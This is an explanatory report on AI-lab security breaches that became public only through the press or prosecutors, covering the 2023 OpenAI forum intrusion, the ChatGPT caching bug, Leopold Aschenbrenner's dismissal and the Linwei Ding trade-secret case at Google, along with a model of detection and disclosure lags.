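# Security breaches at AI labs that became public only through the press or prosecutors

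## How a breach at an AI company becomes known outside it

In early 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging system of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public did not learn of the breach until July 2024, when the New York Times first reported it. Other papers also ran the story, including The Star, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

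In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. The indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), puts the number of files at more than 500. The public learned of the copying on 6 March 2024, when the US Attorney General announced the charges at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco (Fortune, 2024).

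Both companies are AI labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable AI models; Anthropic and xAI are others. Each had a security event, which here means unauthorised access to, or copying of, a lab's systems, files or conversations by an outsider or an insider. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include both cases. Ding's job allowed him to read the kind of material he copied, and the OpenAI intruder never reached the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. But in both cases information left the company against its wishes, and outsiders found out months later from someone other than the company.

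### What an AI lab has to steal

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model immediately, without doing any research. Weights are files, so a lab can keep them on a few well-guarded servers and monitor the data that leaves those servers.

Research secrets are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as better ways to train a model, clean its data or run it cheaply once it is finished. This knowledge is scattered over code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and the study adds that some of it can be conveyed in a brief conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive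 of Anthropic, has described "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. He was asking for government help, so the dollar figure deserves some caution, but the experts RAND consulted also said that such secrets can be very small.

A stolen method gives the thief an advantage in every later model they train, provided they also have the chips, data and engineers to use it, but it does not give them a model to run. The advantage can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

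Google also designs its own chip for training and running AI models, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Ding's files covered TPUs, systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Labs hold their training data too, along with whatever their customers have typed or uploaded.

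Much of this can legally qualify as a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime in the United States. It is the more serious crime of economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, which can be hard to prove. The jury convicted Ding of both crimes. In August 2026 the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended any benefit to the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

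Who notices a theft depends on what was taken. Customers whose records are stolen may see odd charges or convincing scam messages, and they have reason to complain. Criminals who lock a company's computers for ransom announce it themselves. But after the theft of a training method, the lab still has the original, its products work as before, and nobody outside has lost anything they would miss. Even if a rival uses the method, outsiders may not be able to tell. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe some insights as "virtually invisible" from outside, such as a training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Where there is a clear trace, the rival may have had the same idea independently, so its progress is poor evidence of theft. Much the same is true of chip designs. Stolen weights would come to light if the thief published them, but probably not if the thief ran them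 in private.

A company also has a reason to keep quiet when a breach has no outside victim. OpenAI's executives decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to the two people who described the event to the Times.

### The steps between an event and the public

A lab may not discover a breach itself. In the breaches that Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation firm, worked on in 2025, the victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases, while an outside party told them in 34% and the attackers did in 14%, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Attackers who come forward mostly want a ransom, and a thief of research secrets has no such motive, so a lab that misses this kind of theft would have to learn of it from an outside party, such as law enforcement. In 2013, federal agents,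 often from the FBI, told more than 3,000 US companies that hackers had been in their systems, according to a Washington Post figure that Brookings repeats.

The detection lag is the time between the start of an event and the lab's discovery of it. Mandiant tracks a similar measure called dwell time. The median was 14 days across all its 2025 cases, but 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy tool, lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so when an intrusion lasts longer than that, the record of how the intruder got in is usually gone by the time anyone looks. Some intruders also wipe the logs. These dwell times cover only breaches that somebody eventually found, and including the undetected ones would lengthen the median.

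Insiders pose a different problem because opening confidential files is part of their job. Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app and turned the notes into PDFs before uploading them, and the theft went undetected for about nineteen months. Secrets that employees reveal in conversation leave no log.

A breach that an analyst dismisses as harmless, or sees only part of, is for most purposes still undetected. Mandiant warns that security teams tend to dismiss minor alerts that turn out to be the first sign of a major intrusion. Google's investigators first caught Ding over a later batch of files and had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything. They found the main theft three weeks afterwards, once they learned that he had pitched his own company to investors in Beijing. Had they stopped at the signed statement, Google would have recorded a minor policy breach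 and not known about the rest.

The news then has to reach the company's executives, but it can easily stop before that. A security team can reset the passwords and close the ticket, or a manager can treat the copying as a personnel matter and accept a resignation. OpenAI's executives told the whole staff at a meeting, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) adds that they also told the board. The more people a company tells internally, the more could later talk to a reporter, so a leak is much less likely if only a handful of security staff ever know.

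Senior managers do not always report a breach to the authorities. Those at OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and saw no threat to national security, so they did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement body. They may well have been right about the hacker, but because they did not report the breach, nobody with investigative powers checked. Reporting a breach to the police does not make it public either, because investigators keep open cases quiet and a prosecution needs a suspect whom they can name and preferably arrest. In the Google case, FBI agents carried out their first search on 6 January 2024, and Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for the next day. When the thief is already abroad, or was never in the country, prosecutors have less to gain from a public charge, and the case can close without one.

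Finally, the event has to be made public through some channel, which can be the company itself, the press, a prosecution, a civil suit, an outside researcher, or another victim of the same attacker. The OpenAI intrusion became known through the press, and the Google theft through a prosecution.

Outside researchers more often expose a weakness than a theft. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations unencrypted, and that OpenAI fixed it. The flaw's existence does not establish whether anyone had used it to read those conversations. When one attacker hits many organisations at once, any one of the victims can make the campaign public. The campaign that brought the heads of four technology companies before the US Senate in 2021 had reached nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

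Companies seldom volunteer that they have been breached. Claims Journal's *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike Executives Face Senate Grilling* (2021) described a "widespread reluctance" among organisations to identify themselves as victims of hacking. In Reuters' *Scores of U.S. firms keep quiet about cyber-attacks* (2012), Shawn Henry, who had recently been the FBI's top cybercrime official, said that "lots of breaches in every industry" never became public. Henry had just joined a company that sells protection against such breaches, which is a reason to discount the remark a little, but the FBI job had also put Henry in a position to know.

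The disclosure lag is the time from a lab's discovery of a breach to public knowledge of it. For Google it was about ten weeks, counting from the discovery of the main theft. For OpenAI it was at least fourteen months, counting from the staff meeting because the Times gave no date for the discovery.

These steps don't always happen in this order. An employee can leak the news at any point after the lab detects the breach, and outsiders sometimes know about it before the lab does. In 2013, many of the companies that federal agents notified of a breach had not known about it.

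### Undetected and undisclosed events

An event is undetected if the lab itself has not noticed it, and undisclosed if the lab knows of it but has not made it public. The two look identical from outside, and people who worry about hidden breaches often confuse them, but they require different evidence.

When a lab detects a breach but doesn't disclose it, some people know what happened. Journalists can find them, courts can order them to hand over documents, and researchers can survey security staff anonymously about what their employers kept quiet. These methods don't work if the lab never detected the breach, because even its best-informed and most candid employee would say that nothing had happened. Evidence then has to come from other sources. Hired attackers can test whether the lab detects them, police may find the lab's files on a suspect's computer, and investigators can draw on what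 they know about how long similar intrusions lasted elsewhere. For the same reason, a law that requires labs to report breaches can reveal only the breaches they have detected.

A breach can go undetected at first and then undisclosed. Ding's main theft went undetected until the last days of 2023 and then undisclosed for another ten weeks.

The surfacing probability of a given kind of event is the chance that it ever becomes public. Let *d* be the chance that the lab detects the event before anyone else exposes it, *s* the chance that an event the lab has detected goes on to become public, and *u* the chance that an event the lab has missed comes out anyway, through some outsider. Then

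surfacing probability = *d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *u*

For stolen customer data, *u* may be sizeable, because customers and criminals can both reveal a breach. For research secrets it is presumably small, because there is no outside victim, and the probability that a breach becomes public is roughly *d* × *s*. A lab with poor detection and frank management could then have the same number of publicly known breaches as a lab with excellent detection and secretive management, so counting those breaches cannot distinguish the two.

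### Why the public cases are a selected sample

A shopkeeper who judges shoplifters by the ones she catches will conclude that they are clumsy, because the skilled ones get away. Her cases are a selected sample, meaning that the thing she wants to learn about, the shoplifters' skill, affects which cases she sees.

The breaches at Google and OpenAI became public for reasons other than the damage they did. Ding presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference, and his start-up circulated a document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform. The conference led Google to search its logs. A thief who kept quiet and stayed in his job would not have prompted that search. OpenAI had told its entire staff about the intrusion there, and employees were already at odds over security. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had written to the board about security and later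 alluded to the breach on a podcast before the Times had the details.

Some of the breaches that stay hidden may be worse than the public ones, since the most skilful intruders are the hardest to find. But companies also have little reason to announce trivial events, so the hidden breaches probably include many that hardly matter. Mandiant's figures do not show whether hidden breaches are generally worse, because they include only breaches that somebody has found and called in investigators to examine. The public cases set a minimum for the number of breaches and show that lags of a year or more occur, but they are a poor guide to the typical breach.

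## The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging

Most of what the public knows about this breach comes from one New York Times story, published on 4 July 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the fullest text; the version in The Star omits the notice to the board and part of OpenAI's reply. The reporters relied on two people familiar with the incident, who stayed anonymous because they were discussing sensitive company information. The Times disclosed that it had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to read the story with a little care, though OpenAI's own statements support its main claims.

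### What the sources said and what OpenAI confirmed

According to the two people, the hacker copied details of how OpenAI designs its AI from the employees' forum. The weights presumably stayed safe, since the hacker never reached the systems that hold them. Forum posts can still reveal useful information, such as which approaches a team tried and dropped. Neither the two sources nor OpenAI have said how many messages the hacker copied or described their contents further, so the messages could have included a valuable training method or only gossip about one.

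Executives told staff about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco offices in April 2023. They also told the board, but not the public or the FBI.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this on the record. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had dealt with the incident and shared it with the board. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a spokesperson's email adding that OpenAI had also told employees and had fixed "the underlying issue". In its most detailed statement, given to Business Insider for *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024), the company described the hacker as a private individual without government affiliation and said that the breach had affected no source code repositories. That article wrongly says that OpenAI told no one about the breach and calls Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee,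 a board member, but the statement came directly from the company.

Several facts therefore rest on the anonymous sources alone, including the April date, the theft from the forum, the executives' reasons for silence and the decision not to call the FBI. The FBI decision is the most awkward of these for OpenAI, and the company did not deny it in any of the three statements, which is some evidence that it is true. The assurance about source code covers only repositories, where programmers store their code, and not lines of code pasted into a chat message.

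### Testing the reasons for silence

The executives' first reason was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Only OpenAI could check this, but nobody has contradicted it. It is a good reason for not writing to customers, who would not have needed to change passwords or cancel cards. It is a weaker reason for telling nobody outside the company, because other labs presumably kept similar discussions on similar systems and could have looked for the same flaw. In July 2023, about three months after the staff meeting, OpenAI and other leading labs gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety and security, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). Government officials deciding how far to rely on those commitments would have wanted to know that a hacker had recently been reading the company's research forum. It is not publicly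 known whether OpenAI told the White House privately.

The second reason was that the executives took the hacker for a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security. It is unclear how certain they could have been about this.

A company investigating its own breach can see which account the intruder used, which internet addresses the connections came from, what tools the intruder ran and when. A competent intruder can disguise most of this by working through rented servers or other people's computers. To identify the intruder, somebody then has to ask the hosting firm or the email provider who its customer was, and such firms generally want a legal order before they answer. Police can obtain one quietly, but a company would usually have to file a lawsuit, which could well have made the breach public. The FBI can also compare an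 intrusion with those at other victims and with what intelligence agencies know, which no single company can do. So without a police investigation, "no known ties" may mean little more than that OpenAI found none in its own records. First impressions of an intruder can be badly wrong, as Google's were in the Ding case, even though the investigators knew the man's name.

OpenAI could have had much stronger evidence about the hacker's identity if the hacker had contacted the company. Some hackers contact their victims to ask for money or to claim credit for finding a flaw, and they may reveal enough to be identified. Such contact would help explain the executives' confidence, but the sources did not say how OpenAI had reached its view. The company's description of the hacker to Business Insider was also more definite than the belief the two sources reported to the Times, and nothing public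 explains the difference.

Even if the hacker was a private individual, the breach could have affected national security, because a private individual can sell what they steal. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer specialising in cybersecurity, told Jackson that both state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies, but gave no figures to support this opinion. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* reports that some OpenAI employees worried that if a private individual could get in, so could China. OpenAI had since fixed the flaw, but a foreign intelligence service would have the time and money to look for others.

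In OpenAI's defense, the company closed the hole and told its entire staff and its board, who were the people able to improve security. An executive who wanted a cover-up would be unlikely to have announced the breach to a room full of employees. As a private company, OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform, and other hackers would have learned from an announcement where its researchers discussed their work. The potential harm may also have been modest. The Times's reporters wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that AI systems posed a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told them that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She had a commercial interest in sounding calm, but if she was right, the theft of some forum posts from early 2023 should have been less harmful than the theft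 of a whole model in 2024.

This is a reasonable defence of not telling the public, but a much weaker one of not telling the FBI, which would not normally have publicised a report. Reporting the intrusion would have taken some staff time, given up some of OpenAI's control over its records and created a small risk that a prosecution might one day make the story public. But somebody would have checked the belief on which the company's whole assessment rested.

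### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

OpenAI handled another leak at about the same time quite differently. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, it made a server change that triggered a bug in ChatGPT, and some users began to see the titles of other users' conversations.

The cause, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, was a bug in open-source software. ChatGPT's servers cached users' details to avoid searching the main database every time, and they reached the cache through a shared pool of connections. Each connection returned answers in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the next request on that connection received that answer instead. This usually produced an error, but occasionally the data was of the type the second request expected, and one user saw another user's information. The change that Monday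 caused a jump in cancellations, which made these mix-ups more likely.

Besides chat titles, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day. Within the week it contacted the affected subscribers and published an apology and a technical account that named the faulty software library.

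OpenAI was forced into part of this openness, because users had already seen other people's chat titles and could hardly miss the outage. But it discovered the exposure of payment details through its own further investigation, and it believed that the number of people whose data anyone had actually seen was extremely low. It could probably have kept that exposure secret, but it published the figure anyway.

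The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI's rule was to tell the people whose data had leaked. That would explain why it told customers about the March leak of their data but told only its staff and board about the hacker, who took the company's own secrets. The rule is defensible as a way to protect customers, and the law on personal data pushes companies towards it. But it never requires a lab to announce a theft of research, however serious. If other labs follow it too, the incidents they don't disclose will mostly be the kind that matters for the race to build better models. OpenAI has also never published a technical account of the intrusion like the one it wrote about the March bug, even after the Times revealed the intrusion.

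### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The April announcement led some OpenAI employees to fear that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way, and to question how seriously their managers took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner is the only critic whose story is public in any detail. He joined OpenAI in 2023 on its new "superalignment" team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people (Goldman, 2025).

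Aschenbrenner gave his version in June 2024, a month before the Times story, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later there was what he called "a major security incident", and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had begun to press them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning, and by his account the person who delivered it said that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

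OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told employees it was for leaking. He told Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can). He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and that colleagues did this all the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him explicitly that it was firing him rather than warning him again because he already had a warning for the security memo.

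OpenAI denies this. Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) gives a third version, citing a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Aschenbrenner's own account involves three researchers, not journalists.

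OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that the company accused him of leaking and that he had complained to the board about security. They disagree about whether the complaint led the company to choose a harsher penalty. Aschenbrenner's account is detailed and includes some unflattering admissions, such as that he had not been very diplomatic and had at first forgotten whom he had shared the document with. But he is describing his own dismissal, and neither the warning nor the dismissal letter appears to be public. OpenAI had not answered Transformer's request for comment when *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* appeared in June. Aschenbrenner was free to give the interview because he had refused to sign the company's agreement for departing staff, giving up close to a million dollars in equity.

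### Whether his "major security incident" was the same one

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on a podcast, and most later coverage treats the incident he mentioned and the intrusion as the same event, though the dates make this doubtful.

According to the Times, the hacker broke in early in 2023, executives told the staff in April, and Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board at some point after the breach. By Aschenbrenner's account, he had joined OpenAI and written the memo before the incident. Both accounts can describe the same breach only if he was working at OpenAI by early 2023. But Bourgeois said the incident the Times was asking about was one that the company had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company."

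Other evidence supports her on this point. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI fired him "right before my cliff", the date when an employee's first shares become their own. At American start-ups this usually comes after one year, which would put his arrival in late April 2023 or soon afterwards. Patel remarked that the superalignment team had only just started when Aschenbrenner joined, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. If he arrived in spring or summer, wrote a memo, and saw a major incident a few weeks after that, the incident is very unlikely to have happened before the April staff meeting.

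He joined just after the meeting, so he may have heard about the intrusion only later, perhaps some weeks after writing the memo, and then remembered it as happening when he heard of it. The Times reporters had inside sources and believed that he meant this breach. Bourgeois also included the breach among the things he had mischaracterised, although she may only have been answering the reporters' question. The published transcript does not establish which incident he meant. It once had a link at the words "major security incident", and it now has a footnote explaining that the linked item "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", without identifying the item.

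Two separate incidents therefore seem somewhat more likely than one. If there were two, OpenAI had another security incident in 2023 that one of its employees considered major, and the public knows about it only from a passing remark in a podcast more than four hours long.

### The senators' letter and the reply

On 22 July 2024 five senators, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, citing the Times story twice. Their twelve questions, which Schatz's office published in full, included whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity and how OpenAI would prevent "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. They did not ask why the company had kept the intrusion from the FBI. Surprisingly, given that they had just read about one undisclosed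 breach, they also did not ask whether there had been others.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, about two weeks before the deadline. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Kwon restated a promise to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research over several years. He also pledged not to enforce most agreements that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI, and mentioned a new committee reviewing its safety and security. The Washington Post's account, in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), adds that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of its latest model. Neither report mentions an answer about the intrusion. OpenAI has said that it opened the Integrity Line, an anonymous telephone and web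 line for employees to raise concerns, in April 2024, the month it dismissed Aschenbrenner.

Congress then turned to the treatment of whistleblowers. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley demanded records of OpenAI's agreements with its employees, which his staff had requested twice in July and not received. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how the company protected people who complained, as The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reported. These letters may have made it easier for OpenAI's staff to talk about a future breach, but they produced no new facts about the 2023 intrusion.

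### The disclosure lag and the remaining gaps

The disclosure lag was about fifteen months, or at most about eighteen if OpenAI noticed the hacker in the first days of January 2023. The detection lag was probably short by comparison. If the hacker first got in early in 2023, OpenAI found out within four months, far quicker than Google was with Ding. If Aschenbrenner's remark was about the same breach, the disclosure lag could be counted as a month shorter, since Transformer repeated the remark in early June. But he had given no details, and readers could not have learned from it that anyone had stolen anything.

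Later accounts have added very little. Goldman spoke to more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, acquaintances and former colleagues for her October 2025 profile, which covers his dismissal and his hedge fund at length but contains nothing new about the hacker. There are no court filings to consult either, because no prosecution or civil suit over the intrusion is publicly known. The Google case is much better documented because prosecutors had to prove it.

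OpenAI has not said how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted, or whether its own security staff or someone else discovered the intrusion. Nor has it said whether it ever identified the hacker or what happened to the copied material. It is also unclear whether the company told Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in it. The sources said only that the hacker had taken no partner's information, but such a large investor might reasonably have expected to be told that OpenAI's own information had been stolen.

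## The theft of Google's AI chip secrets and the prosecution of Linwei Ding

At Linwei Ding's trial in January 2026, members of Google's security staff had to explain on the witness stand how they had missed almost a year of copying. Nobody at OpenAI has had to answer such questions in public about the 2023 intrusion.

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design companies before he joined Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics chips run AI programs efficiently in Google's data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about the hardware there. According to The Wire China's coverage of the trial, he took notes from his first day, copying text or screenshots from Google's intranet into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop. In 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies without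 much success. In May 2022, the month he made his first upload, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer.

### From the first upload to the arrest

Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). The last column counts the days since the first upload.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account | 0 |
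| 13 June 2022 | Rongshu offers him the job of chief technology officer | 23 |
| 29 October 2022 | He flies to China, where he stays until 25 March 2023 | 161 |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of the main uploads | 346 |
| 30 May 2023 | He applies to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, as head of his own company, Zhisuan | 374 |
| 24 November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | 552 |
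| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google notices | 560 |
| 8 December 2023 | He talks to a Google investigator and signs a statement that he has deleted everything | 566 |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | 572 |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns, giving 5 January as his last day | 584 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing pitch, searches his network history and finds the main uploads | 587 |
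| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home | 595 |
| 6 March 2024 | The court unseals the indictment, and agents arrest him | 655 |

The theft therefore went undetected for 587 days, nearly five times the median of 122 days that Mandiant found for espionage cases in 2025. It became public 68 days after it was detected. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the delay before the public learned of the breach came after it was discovered.

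Google reacted much faster to the 2 December upload. Its security staff saw that Ding had moved 66 files to a personal account, and because some contained information about other employees, they suspected he was about to change jobs and poach colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, called him by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m., and Fuller later told the jury the room was very dark and Ding did not appear to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed the deletion statement, and Fuller closed the case.

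The statement was false because the main batch was still in Ding's first account. According to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. That was after 12 December, so he had already signed the statement. If Fuller had searched the record of Ding's earlier uploads on 8 December, Google would probably have found the theft before Ding made that copy.

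Late on 28 December, someone outside Google told its security staff about the Beijing presentation. Nobody has publicly identified the source. Within about an hour, the staff suspended Ding's access to the intranet. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. Google's records of his network activity still showed the uploads, and the FBI found the files in his personal account on 13 January.

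Google collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January and referred the case to the FBI on 5 January, two days before the flight. Early on 6 January, agents broke down his door and took his passport. They questioned him without reading him his rights, and the judge later excluded the interview from the trial.

### What Ding copied

The first indictment covered the design specifications of the fourth and sixth versions of Google's TPU chip. It also covered the specifications of the graphics chips (GPUs) in Google's data centres and the design of its cluster management system, which assigns work to the chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* called this software the "brain" of the data centres. A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the work over thousands of them, and a company that does this badly wastes much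 of its hardware. Ding told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system. The charges did not mention model weights.

Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely, mainly because they count different things. In March 2024 prosecutors alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 files. By February 2025 they had raised this to more than 1,000, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that the total at trial was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, but that the case focused on the 105 documents the government called trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in the announcement of the verdict refers only to those 105, which came to 2,425 pages, about a sixth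 of the total.

Prosecutors have not explained publicly why the number of files rose from 500 to more than 1,000. They had probably reviewed only part of the material when they brought the first charges, although the FBI had held the contents of Ding's account for almost two months by then. Early figures for a breach are even less reliable when nobody has recovered the stolen files.

The two sides disagreed about how useful the documents were. A prosecutor told the jury that they let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, had read the 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. Their usefulness depends on who has them, since a large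 chip company might save years of trial and error, but Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anybody, or that he had opened his notes after uploading them.

### How the copying got past Google's safeguards

Prosecutors had to show that Google took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, so they described its security in the indictment and had a strong incentive to describe it favourably. Testimony at trial gave a less favourable account of that security.

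Google ran software that logged file transfers from company devices and flagged suspicious ones. It recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, too many for staff to review. At that rate, Ding's 1,255 documents would make up roughly one in 1.7 million of the transfers recorded over the 346 days of his main uploads. To spot suspicious transfers, the software relied on clues such as the names of a document's authors or the internal folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated Ding, testified that copying and pasting the text had removed these clues.

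Prosecutors presented this method as concealment, and it may have been. But Ding had been pasting work documents into Apple Notes long before Rongshu offered him a job, so habit may partly explain why the software didn't detect him. That would be more worrying for Google, because it would mean an employee could go undetected without trying.

Google also compared where employees used their door badges with where they logged in. The indictment gives the example of a badge opening a door in one location while the same employee's account is online in another, which should set off an alert. Ding created almost exactly this mismatch in December 2023, when he left his badge with an intern, who scanned it at Ding's building in California while Ding and his laptop were in China. Google did not flag the mismatch and discovered the trick only on 29 December, from security camera footage. The intern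 testified that employees quite often swiped in for each other after Google tightened its office attendance policy that year. If so, the system may have produced so many mismatches from people who were at home that nobody took them seriously, though this is a guess. The check would not have caught the main theft, because Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents between May and July 2022, months before he left for China, when his badge and laptop were presumably in the same place.

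The travel rules had the same weakness, because limits on network access don't protect files that an employee has already moved to a personal account. Google automatically limited network access for employees visiting China, Iran, North Korea and some other countries, and it told staff to report any remote work from abroad. Ding spent 147 days in China over the winter of 2022–23, and it is unclear whether Google knew.

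Google restricted its most sensitive documents to employees whose work related to them, but Ding's work gave him access. His lawyers argued that the restriction was weak, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. The jury evidently thought the protection reasonable enough for the documents to count as secrets, but protection can meet that legal minimum without being strong enough to stop a thief.

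Google's remaining safeguards were staff training in protecting its property and Ding's own promises, including a signed employment agreement and code of conduct. Such promises make it easier to sue or prosecute a thief afterwards, but the last of them, the deletion statement, helped Ding by giving the investigator a reason to stop looking.

### Whether Google detected the theft or got lucky

Google deserves some credit, because it may well have stopped Ding before he could use what he took. It noticed the upload of 2 December within six days. Its records went back at least nineteen months, while many companies keep theirs for 90 days, so its investigators could reconstruct the main theft as soon as they looked for it. They cut off Ding's access within about an hour of the tip and went to the FBI within about a week.

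But the investigators looked only because of the tip, and the tip depended on Ding having publicized himself. The day after his pitch, MiraclePlus published a biography of him that mentioned Google, yet the news took about five weeks to reach Google. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that other thieves were not "quite as blatantly" open about it. He called the work of Google's security staff on insider threats "horrific".

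Google had evidence against Ding before the tip, but nobody there seems to have noticed it. In August 2023 Ding uploaded a product video for his MiraclePlus application from his work computer, and prosecutors said the technology in it was Google's. Activity logs from that computer recorded a MiraclePlus executive opening the video three days later.

Google might have found the theft without the tip. Ding resigned less than three weeks after telling an investigator that he had no plans to leave, which would have led a careful security team to reopen his case. There is no sign that anyone did so in the two days before the tip arrived. His attempts on 28 December to open a series of internal documents, including some that the system blocked, did not raise an alarm either. But two days between Christmas and New Year is a short time, so the lack of a response is only weak evidence of what Google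 would have done by his last day at work. A review after 7 January would have come too late to stop him from leaving the country.

On balance, Google seems to have caught Ding more through luck than through its monitoring. Its logs were excellent for investigating him once he was a suspect, but poor for identifying suspects. Google may have better evidence of how well its monitoring works, because once its investigators knew how Ding had copied the files, they could have searched every other employee's logs for the same pattern. If they did, Google has not published the result.

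### The charges and the trial

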